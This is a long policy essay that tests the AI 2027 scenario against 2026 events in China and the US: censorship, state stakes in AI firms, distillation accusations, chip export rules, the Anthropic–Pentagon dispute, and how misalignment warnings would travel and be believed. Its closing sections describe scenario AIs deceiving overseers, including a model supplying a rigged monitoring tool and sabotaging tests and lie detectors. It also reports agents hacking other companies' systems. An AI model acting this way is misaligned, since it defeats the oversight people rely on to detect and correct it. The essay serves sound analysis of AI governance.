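The evidence against a Chinese government drive to build AGI comes mostly from national plans, leaders' speeches and budgets, while the evidence for one comes mostly from research institutes, city governments and company founders. National plans are a better guide to what the leadership will pay for, but they are diplomatic documents that foreigners read. None of these sources records what Xi's advisers tell him in private.

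Censorship makes the public debate harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against mistaking silence for agreement. Censors have removed articles that asked the government to allow foreign AI tools, and company leaders avoid discussing what AI is for because they know the state will decide that. A Chinese founder who shared AI 2027's view of superintelligence might have good reason not to say so publicly.

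Censorship could also be a clue to what the government thinks. In April 2025, researchers analysed nine Chinese-language items about AI 2027 from the first few days after its publication. They had searched news sites, forums, video platforms, blogs and microblogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more. Many of the reports left out the race with the United States and Chinese espionage. One article, which appeared on two mainstream news sites, included a timeline with every event involving China removed. A video account posted the start of a long interview with two of the scenario's authors but stopped before the discussion of the race. Some less prominent writers were franker, including a blogger who described the theft of American model weights but used a nickname for China.

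By the researchers' descriptions, four of the nine items left out the race, four discussed it and one mentioned it briefly. This shows that both sanitised and fuller versions existed, but not how common either was. The nine weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, four in nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

The researchers also couldn't determine who made the cuts. They thought self-censorship was the most likely explanation but couldn't rule out instructions from editors or officials. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the cuts were specific to AGI. Chinese editors might remove the same kind of material from any American article about rivalry with China.

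AI 2027's website remained accessible in China without special software. The researchers suggested that consistent blocking of such forecasts could be a sign that Beijing had come to see AGI as a national security matter. But most of the nine items had tiny audiences, which may be why the censors left the subject alone.

### Has Beijing pooled its companies and compute?

AI 2027 has China start to centralise its AI companies, researchers and chips in mid-2026, which can now be compared with what happened.

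The state did put more money into AI companies. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state-backed investment has reshaped the funding of Chinese technology. According to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an Indonesian account of a *Fortune* report, government-linked investors took part in over 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Since April 2026, strategically important AI companies have reportedly needed official approval before accepting American investment.

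DeepSeek is the obvious real-world counterpart to DeepCent, and it had previously avoided outside investors. Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian account of a *Financial Times* report, says China's main state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, at a valuation of about $45 billion. The fund had not publicly backed any other developer of large language models. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) says a different investor, a state fund for the AI industry, was close to a deal. By July, Graylin was describing DeepSeek as partially state-owned and a national champion.

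A government can own a stake in a company without controlling it. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round himself and kept control of the company. Private technology companies also invested, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. At about the same time, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other US developers. Few people would call that a merger of the American AI industry.

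Chinese companies also kept competing. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, counted 381 Chinese unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, and put DeepSeek's funding round at $7.4 billion. The Information reported nearly $16 billion, which may refer to a different round. Either amount is more than all Chinese AI start-ups raised from venture investors in the second quarter of 2025. Singer cited that quarter's slump in September 2025 when he predicted that a shortage of capital would defeat the AI+ plan. In July 2026, DeepSeek's rival Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model powerful enough to alarm policymakers in Washington.

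Companies are dropping out of China's expensive AI market. Graylin saw far fewer models at the 2026 World AI Conference than the hundred or more on show a year before. This could look like centralisation, but it is quite different from companies handing their research to a state-run collective.

Local officials have reasons to resist a single national project. Graylin reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so each wants AI companies in their own area. Xi complained about the resulting duplication in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He seemed worried about waste, which might lead him to cut local projects without creating a national one. Allison's second and third models, organisational routine and bargaining among officials, predict China's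 behaviour better here than his first.

China's reliance on foreign hardware is a further obstacle to moving its most advanced AI work to a guarded site at home. Developers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. They still trained their most advanced models mainly on American hardware belonging to partners outside China. Huawei is trying to compensate by using more chips, and at the conference it introduced a system that links up to 8,192 of them. But to train its best models at home, China would have to accept worse hardware or smuggle in a great many chips.

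None of these accounts describes a pooled national project, but a secret one might leave few public traces. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that such a project exists at 30%, and the chance that outsiders would have noticed it if it did at 60%. Seeing no sign of it should lower that 30% to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. If outsiders had a 20% chance of noticing, the estimate would fall only to about 26%.

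A project as large as AI 2027's should be relatively easy to notice, because private companies would lose access to most new chips. Developers complained to Graylin about a chip shortage, but they blamed American export controls. A smaller project, with a few hundred researchers and tens of thousands of chips, would be much easier to hide.

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their tone in public. The stake in DeepSeek and the AGI phrase in the Five-Year Plan are small moves in that direction. The scenario's timing looks wrong so far, though Beijing could still centralise quickly. Wang notes that the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked. A government that can do this could probably make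 companies share their research quickly.

### Does China steal what it cannot build?

In AI 2027, Chinese operatives copy an American model's weights. But the main accusations of 2026 concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) puts the alleged exchanges at over 13 million for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company that most resembles DeepCent, therefore accounted for about 1% of the alleged total. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and others to a congressional committee earlier that month.

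Anthropic based its claim on internet addresses, data about the requests, and similar observations by other, unnamed companies. Such evidence would reveal a campaign of this kind, but outsiders haven't been able to examine it. Anthropic also told Fox News that it couldn't say precisely how much the Chinese models had improved (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions on China, and the accusation helps make the case for them.

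The US government made the same allegation in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy and accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns since at least 2024. Their allegation carries more weight than a competitor's complaint, although the agencies work for a government that is also a party to the rivalry.

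China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that it also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. It's therefore unclear whether the ministry denies that the companies used distillation or only that they did anything wrong.

The Chinese state's role in the campaigns is what matters most for the scenarios. The agencies said the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, observed that Chinese leaders had pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but hadn't pressed them in the same way over training methods. If the accusations are true, the evidence fits a government that tolerates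 copying better than one that directs it.

Distillation is also less powerful than stealing the weights. A company that distils a model gets only samples of its answers, and still needs its own model and the compute to train it. Distillation could help Chinese companies stay within a few months of the best public American models, but they couldn't use it on models they can't access, such as the ones OpenBrain keeps for internal use in AI 2027.

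None of these accusers alleges that China copied the weights of a leading American model. This is poor evidence that it hasn't happened, since a successful spy leaves few traces and a company that discovered a theft might keep it quiet. If the distillation claims are accurate, they suggest that at least some Chinese developers will break a rival's rules to catch up. Whether the state would risk an intelligence operation to catch up depends more on how decisive its leaders think AGI would be.

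### Could AI move Beijing to act against Taiwan?

The evidence is thinnest on Taiwan. Xi didn't mention the island in his Shanghai speech, but he would be unlikely to announce a reason to attack it while speaking to foreign guests about cooperation. Some users of a Chinese forum responded to AI 2027 by calling for unification with Taiwan, but their posts are weak evidence of what the leadership intends. Readers therefore have to judge the assumption about Taiwan mainly by asking what Beijing would gain from an attack.

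One possible motive for invading Taiwan is to capture the factories of TSMC, which makes the most advanced AI chips. This looks like a poor plan, because the factories could be damaged in the fighting and they depend on foreign equipment and materials that other governments would presumably cut off. Graylin's contacts in China wanted permission to buy from TSMC, and thought China was about five years from having usable machines of its own for making the most advanced chips.

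The other motive is to deny the chips to the United States. This makes more sense for a government that expects to lose the race, but it would hurt China too, because the American chips that its companies rent abroad also come from Taiwan. It would also work slowly, because a blockade stops new chips from arriving but leaves existing datacentres running. Suppose American compute doubles every year and a blockade stops all growth for six months. The United States would then have 1/√2, or about 71%, of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would be a serious loss over several years, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion already under way, and that is the stage of AI 2027 at which China is most desperate.

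A denial attack is therefore most plausible if Chinese leaders become convinced that AGI is decisive while it is still several years away, and they have shown little sign of this belief in public so far. The danger could increase if China becomes self-reliant in advanced chips, because it would then have less to lose if Taiwan's factories closed. Tighter American export controls could speed up that self-reliance by giving Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips.

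Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI, so China might also attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Such an attack would disrupt the AI race just as badly, but it wouldn't support the scenarios' explanation of why China would attack.

### Would Beijing accept a pause if it were frightened?

In AI 2027's race ending, China's General Secretary is frightened and seeks a pause. Real Chinese leaders would do the same only if they took the danger from AI seriously and responded to their fear with restraint.

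China's leaders seem to take some dangers more seriously than before. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati says this is his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that his tone had similarly hardened in a speech to scientists nine days earlier. Prominent Chinese scientists have given stronger warnings. Fu quotes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads an AI college at Tsinghua University, on the "existential risks" of large language models.

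Arcesati thinks Xi may not have misaligned AI in mind. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a broad concern with preserving human judgement and power. The Five-Year Plan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

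Accounts conflict on how far this concern has spread. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with the head of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, describes national safety standards that explicitly cover loss of control. Graylin found that AI companies largely left the risk out of their priorities, that developers treated safety as complying with the rules, and that regulators cared mainly about politically sensitive content. Both may be right, because a standard can list a danger that few people are working on. Graylin concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with Beijing, and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

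China has been willing to slow its own companies down. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown from 2020 to 2022 in which the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped a major share listing and imposed new rules on algorithms. In 2023, the search company Baidu waited months for permission to open its chatbot to the public. A leadership that puts political control ahead of growth might also slow companies down for the sake of safety.

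But another of Singer and Sheehan's findings fits AI 2027 poorly. Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to promote growth when they feel weak. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 convinced them that China had fallen behind, while the economy was also in trouble. Regulators published very strict draft rules for generative AI the following April, then softened them by July after scholars and companies objected. In AI 2027, China is most interested in a pause when it is furthest behind, but this pattern suggests that it would then loosen rules and speed up development.

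The pattern doesn't rule out a treaty, since restraining China's companies alone is very different from a pause that also stops the Americans. A government that is losing the race has a strong reason to want its rival to stop, even if it doesn't fear misalignment. American officials might therefore reasonably suspect that Beijing was using safety as an excuse to catch up.

Fear of the United States could therefore encourage China to speed up unless both countries stop, while fear of AI could give it a reason to slow down even if it is ahead. In *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu suggests that Beijing has begun to talk more about safety because Chinese models are approaching the frontier, which fits Singer and Sheehan's pattern. If she's right, China may take the danger more seriously as it catches up, and a narrow American lead would be less of an obstacle to a pause than supporters of racing assume.

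## Does the US government behave as the scenarios assume?

American politics leaves a fuller public record than Chinese politics because companies sue the government, agencies publish their rules and voters remove officials. In AI 2027, the White House learns early what the leading company has built and comes to rely on that company. The government concentrates the country's compute there and keeps tightening chip controls, with little interference from Congress, the courts, the states or voters. Most of this happens in 2027, the scenario's decisive year, so events up to early December 2026 can't disprove it, but they show what kind of government would enter that year.

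### What the White House learns, and when

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 partly because the officials might find out anyway, and partly because the White House can help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and slowing its competitors. The briefing moves AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way.

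US officials started working with AI companies earlier than the story predicted. In the story, the Department of Defense begins contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026. The actual US military had used Anthropic's Claude in classified systems before then, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian account of reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters.

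Officials don't learn what a company is training next by buying its current product. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises it as a call for agencies to work with companies to harden computer systems and protect American technology from theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order (Fortune, 2026), so it probably contained few requests that they were unwilling to meet.

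The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, also leaves officials dependent on the companies. In the text quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The reports go to an independent committee of the company's board.

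None of these four steps involves reporting to the government, so a company could keep every promise and the president could still first learn about a dangerous model from a newspaper. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On the same day, he told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so "super intelligence" in US official documents now often just means AI.

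On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Both sides also repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. The government had therefore assessed at least one new capability itself, although it's unclear whether officials learned of it before the public did.

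A company also can't tell the government what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. If a developer doesn't know what its own model is doing, its early briefing could wrongly reassure the president.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

In AI 2027, officials mostly accept OpenBrain's assurances that its models are obedient. The best-documented dispute of 2026 was about whether an AI company or the government decides what an obedient model may do, a question that barely comes up in the scenario.

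The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its systems. He issued the formal determination four days later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials from both parties' administrations argued that the department had reached its conclusion before it found reasons for it.

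Anthropic sued twice because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports the dissenting judge's view that the law doesn't treat a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

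The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

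Four days after the appeals court upheld the label, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord alongside the president. One part of the government was treating the company as a danger to the military while another relied on it to police its own models. A scenario that gives the government a single level of trust in its leading AI company can't represent this difference.

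The dispute also changes how the vote on Agent-4 might go. Executives at a real company would know that the government had already punished a developer over its restrictions, which could make them less willing to stop using their best model against the Pentagon's wishes. But a company may be able to withstand such punishment. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing.

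### Six signatories and a president who won't slow down

The US government hasn't chosen one AI company to back over the others. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, along with OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the meeting without signing, including the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon. Excluding Anthropic from defence work may help its rivals win contracts, but it is a much smaller step than seizing one company's datacentres and giving them to another.

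The administration did set up a central body in October, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC chairman therefore helps to coordinate the national effort while overseeing an inquiry into the companies expected to carry it out.

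Trump resembles the president in AI 2027 on the speed of development. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders urge the president on, whereas in September 2026 some technology executives were suggesting a slower pace. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, Trump doesn't share their fears and maintains that nobody can hold the technology back.

This strengthens one of the story's predictions and weakens another. The president's preference for racing doesn't seem to depend on private advice from company leaders, so replacing his advisers might change less than the scenario implies. But private companies can slow down without his permission, and he would then have to force them to continue or find others that were willing. Competition gives each company a reason to keep going, and the accord doesn't commit them to any pace.

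### Chip exports and the missing single mind

In AI 2027, Washington tightens its chip controls whenever the danger from China seems to grow. The US government introduced the actual controls in 2022 and tightened them over the following years, as the scenario would suggest. But in December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but can still train advanced models.

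Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

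People supported the H200 sales for different reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the Chinese market and had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes months of debate in which some officials seem to have reached a similar view, concluding that selling an older chip could slow China's drive to make its own, as long as China couldn't get the newest designs. Trump got a concession to offer Xi and a share of the proceeds. Huang also wanted to sell the more powerful Blackwell chips but never got permission.

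The Chinese government then undermined the arrangement. Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Beijing wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. Several large companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each. By November, some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why.

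In the same week, BIS tightened another part of the controls, issuing a rule to close the gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign datacentres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

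In its announcement, BIS (2026) oddly described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue it. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. It had also supported the bill on remote access that the House passed in January, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to act. BIS issued the rule without one, so a company might persuade a court that it lacked the authority.

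The two decisions are hard to explain with Allison's Model I, which treats a government as a single rational actor. The US could be selling China old chips to keep it dependent while stopping it from renting new ones, but the limit on renting covers the older H200s too. A Chinese company that had bought 10,000 H200s for use at home could not rent even 1,000 abroad unless someone obtained a licence. Renting would also be a better way than selling to keep China dependent, because the owner of a rented chip can switch it off.

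Model II, organisational routine, explains why the gap lasted, because BIS regulated shipments and a rented chip is never shipped to the person using it. The model explains the two changes of direction less well, because the initiative for each seems to have come from outside BIS's routine.

Model III, bargaining among people with different interests, fits best. Huang had a strong personal relationship with Trump, and export policy loosened after he lobbied. He lost his job amid a scandal in the week before the November rule. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times) links the scandal to an American investigation into possible Chinese espionage and chip smuggling. The timing is weak evidence that his departure led to the rule. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", so work on it probably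 began well before he left. The reference to the Treasury and the National Security Council is better evidence of bargaining, although it doesn't show who objected or why.

No participant had sought this result. Huang lost the sales, the government lost most of its expected tariff revenue, and the officials who hoped to keep China dependent saw Beijing turn the chips away. A scenario writer who looked only at the small number of H200s that reached mainland China might wrongly conclude that Washington had kept its controls fairly tight. A model that assumed steady American resolve would have predicted about the right number for the wrong reason, and would probably fail the next time Beijing wanted to buy.

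### Congress, courts, states and voters

The Anthropic case gives some support to AI 2027's assumption that the courts are too slow to stop OpenBrain. Almost seven months passed between the formal designation and the appeals court's ruling, and the case was still open in November. In the story, OpenBrain goes from its first superhuman coder to the vote on Agent-4 in seven months. A court can issue an injunction much faster than a final judgment, but it is unlikely to settle a technical dispute about misalignment in a few weeks.

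Congress looks more important than it did when AI 2027 came out. In November 2026, Democrats won both the House and the Senate, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that these majorities let Democrats investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. The new members take office in January 2027, a month before OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in the scenario. In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas only after the leak in October, whereas Senator Ed Markey promised AI executives many subpoenas on election night, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

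An opposition Congress can obtain documents and make secrecy harder, but it can't easily give orders to the president, because he can veto its bills and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats also don't necessarily want to slow the race with China. Almost the whole House voted in January to restrict China's access to rented chips.

Voters have turned against AI, though mostly over matters that the scenarios treat as background. Two-thirds told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to datacentres as a factor in key races. Democrats also benefited from a strong national swing, so AI didn't necessarily decide the election.

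The campaign money is an even poorer guide to public opinion. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and takes money from Anthropic, backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Its rival, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation, and its candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled. But many of those candidates held safe seats, so the group's higher success rate is weak evidence that voters agree with it.

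Local votes could affect the race more directly than public opinion does, because OpenBrain's growth depends on very large datacentres. Communities passed many ballot measures against datacentres in November. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of these measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to extra zoning approvals. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Local opposition may therefore move or delay compute without reducing it much. Even a delay of a few months would matter, though, because the American lead in the scenario is only two months.

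State laws could give officials some of the information they lack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's own law takes effect in January 2027. Such laws probably wouldn't have stopped Agent-4, whose misbehaviour was ambiguous, but they give a worried researcher somewhere to report concerns besides the company or the *New York Times*.

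OpenBrain hopes that the White House will override laws like these, but a president needs Congress to pass a law that displaces them or a court to strike them down. Getting such a law through Congress looks harder than it did, because the incoming House includes the lawmakers who wrote California's law and Colorado's similarly ambitious one. But the industry-backed group Leading the Future spent $8 million helping to defeat the lawmaker who wrote New York's law in a primary in June, although Public First had spent almost twice as much to support him.

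### Would a crisis change all this?

A defender of the scenarios can accept most of this record and still think the forecasts are sound. In 2026, almost nobody in government believed that superintelligence was months away. Once the president believed it, lobbying, lawsuits and zoning disputes might matter much less. Aschenbrenner makes this argument when he compares the shock he expects to the first weeks of Covid-19.

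The taxonomy by Amadori and colleagues helps explain why the earlier record might mislead. Under what they call the dominance doctrine, the first state with sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do but leaves the basic order between states intact. Most American politics in 2026, with its arguments over chip sales, electricity and jobs, fits the replacement doctrine, while the officials in AI 2027 act on the dominance doctrine. If real officials came to accept the dominance doctrine, they might well behave differently than they have so far.

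There are already small signs of power moving towards the centre of government. The Treasury and the National Security Council took over the remote-access rule from BIS, the Super Intelligence Force brings senior officials together, and the appeals court gave the Pentagon wide latitude on national security. The Defense Production Act, which the president in AI 2027 relies on, is also available now.

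But centralised power doesn't make a government act as a single decision-maker. Allison found that routine and bargaining shaped decisions even in the Cuban missile crisis, when a handful of people met in secret and the danger was obvious. Covid-19 is an awkward precedent too. Governments did act suddenly, but in the United States state governors issued most of the stay-at-home orders, and they often disagreed with the president and one another.

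The defence becomes an excuse if its supporters can explain away every failed prediction by saying the crisis hasn't started yet. To avoid this, forecasters should name the trigger in advance. AI 2027 suggests the point at which AI does most of the leading company's research. This is a better trigger than "AGI" because people will argue about whether AGI has arrived. It would count heavily against the defence if outside evaluators confirmed that a company had reached this point, and officials who knew were still contradicting one another over chips and contracts several months later.

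Some evidence could come sooner. The Super Intelligence Force has so far agreed on dates with companies that volunteered. The defence would look stronger if the force gained the power to inspect models or stop a training run, particularly after a serious incident. It would also look stronger if an opposition Congress passed a law giving Trump emergency powers over AI. It would look weaker if a worse incident led to more voluntary promises.

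The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is another test of the scenarios' assumptions. The 17 former officials noted that the department excluded the company while remaining interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. A government that put the race first would presumably settle the dispute or seize what it needed. If the department goes without a model it considers vital because neither side will back down, then institutional pride can persist even when the danger is considerable.

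The scenario could still fail if power concentrates too late. The president would have to take control before the company made its irreversible choices, and he might not learn of them in time. In AI 2027 he does intervene early enough, but he leaves the choice to a divided committee.

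## Would an official finding that a model is misaligned be believed?

An official finding of misalignment is a government's public judgement that a particular AI model, its own country's or a rival's, is misaligned. Such a finding could slow a race, because a government that expects a catastrophe has less reason to hurry. But the government making the finding would have to convince people who have good reasons to doubt it. Misalignment is also hard to demonstrate, because investigators have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, records of its reasoning and imperfect measurements of its internal activity.

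People can easily confuse misalignment with security complaints, such as that outsiders can hijack a model or talk it into helping criminals, or with political complaints, such as that a model spreads propaganda. A model can have either kind of fault while pursuing exactly the goals its developers gave it.

### How a warning travels

The leaders of the company that built a model are usually the first to judge a warning about it. They can check it more thoroughly than anyone else because they have the weights, the logs and the staff who trained the model. A safety team gains little from a false alarm, except perhaps more influence and a larger share of the compute, but the leaders lose a great deal if they act on one, so the leaders tend to demand strong evidence. In *AI 2027*, companies already have lie detectors for AI but ignore them because they give so many false alarms. OpenBrain's leaders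 agree to shut Agent-4 down only after isolated copies of it have contradicted one another. According to a note in the scenario, this would be far more than enough evidence for most people.

Good access also stops helping once the model can shape the evidence. In the race ending, Agent-5 supplies a monitoring tool that passes every check but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

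If somebody passes the warning on, the government hears it next. A false alarm could benefit a competing company, or officials who already want more control over the developer. Officials can demand documents and question staff, but they may need the developer's help to interpret what they find. They may also understand the warning as a version of a threat they already fear. In *AI 2027*, for example, defence officials fear a rogue AI mainly as an ally of foreign adversaries. The scenario compares their fear to the story of Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and destroyed it with the armies of its local enemies.

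When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the public has almost no way to check it, because its evidence is circumstantial and newspaper readers have no access to the model. Many people could gain from the alarm, including opposition politicians and the Chinese and Russian governments, whose propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI. A huge backlash follows, but it doesn't prove that voters believe the memo, because the same article reveals that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs and has alarming knowledge of biological weapons. The White House then announces that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established oversight. Other countries could hardly take this as a sign that the United States was about to stop.

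A rival government has the most reason to doubt such a finding, because the government announcing it would gain from any false alarm that slowed its rival down. The rival can check only the evidence it is shown and the results it can reproduce itself.

China's General Secretary becomes frightened in November 2027 after Chinese safety researchers warn him. They have no obvious reason to want an American victory, and he can question them or ask other Chinese experts to repeat their work. This makes their warning more credible than the same warning from Washington. But because he is losing the race, American officials could suspect him of using the warning as an excuse to catch up.

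Even a government that believes a warning may not act on it. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders know about Agent-4 and suspect that their own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. They can't slow down without falling further behind, so they order DeepCent to adopt an alignment method that is supposed to be quick and reduce performance only slightly. Hundreds of experts on each side claim to have such a method. As *AI 2027* points out, when a field has no settled standards, someone in it is nearly always willing to call a given method safe.

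In *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China in June 2028 that its next model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. They offer two ways to prove it, but neither works. If China handed over the weights, Washington would have the model whether or not the accusation was true. Tests in China's own datacentres would protect the weights, but DeepCent-2 may have interfered with them. A note in the scenario considers whether American officials could swear to their claim under an AI lie detector. China wouldn't trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one. Even a perfect detector would show only that the officials believed their claim.

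### Cheap talk and costly signals

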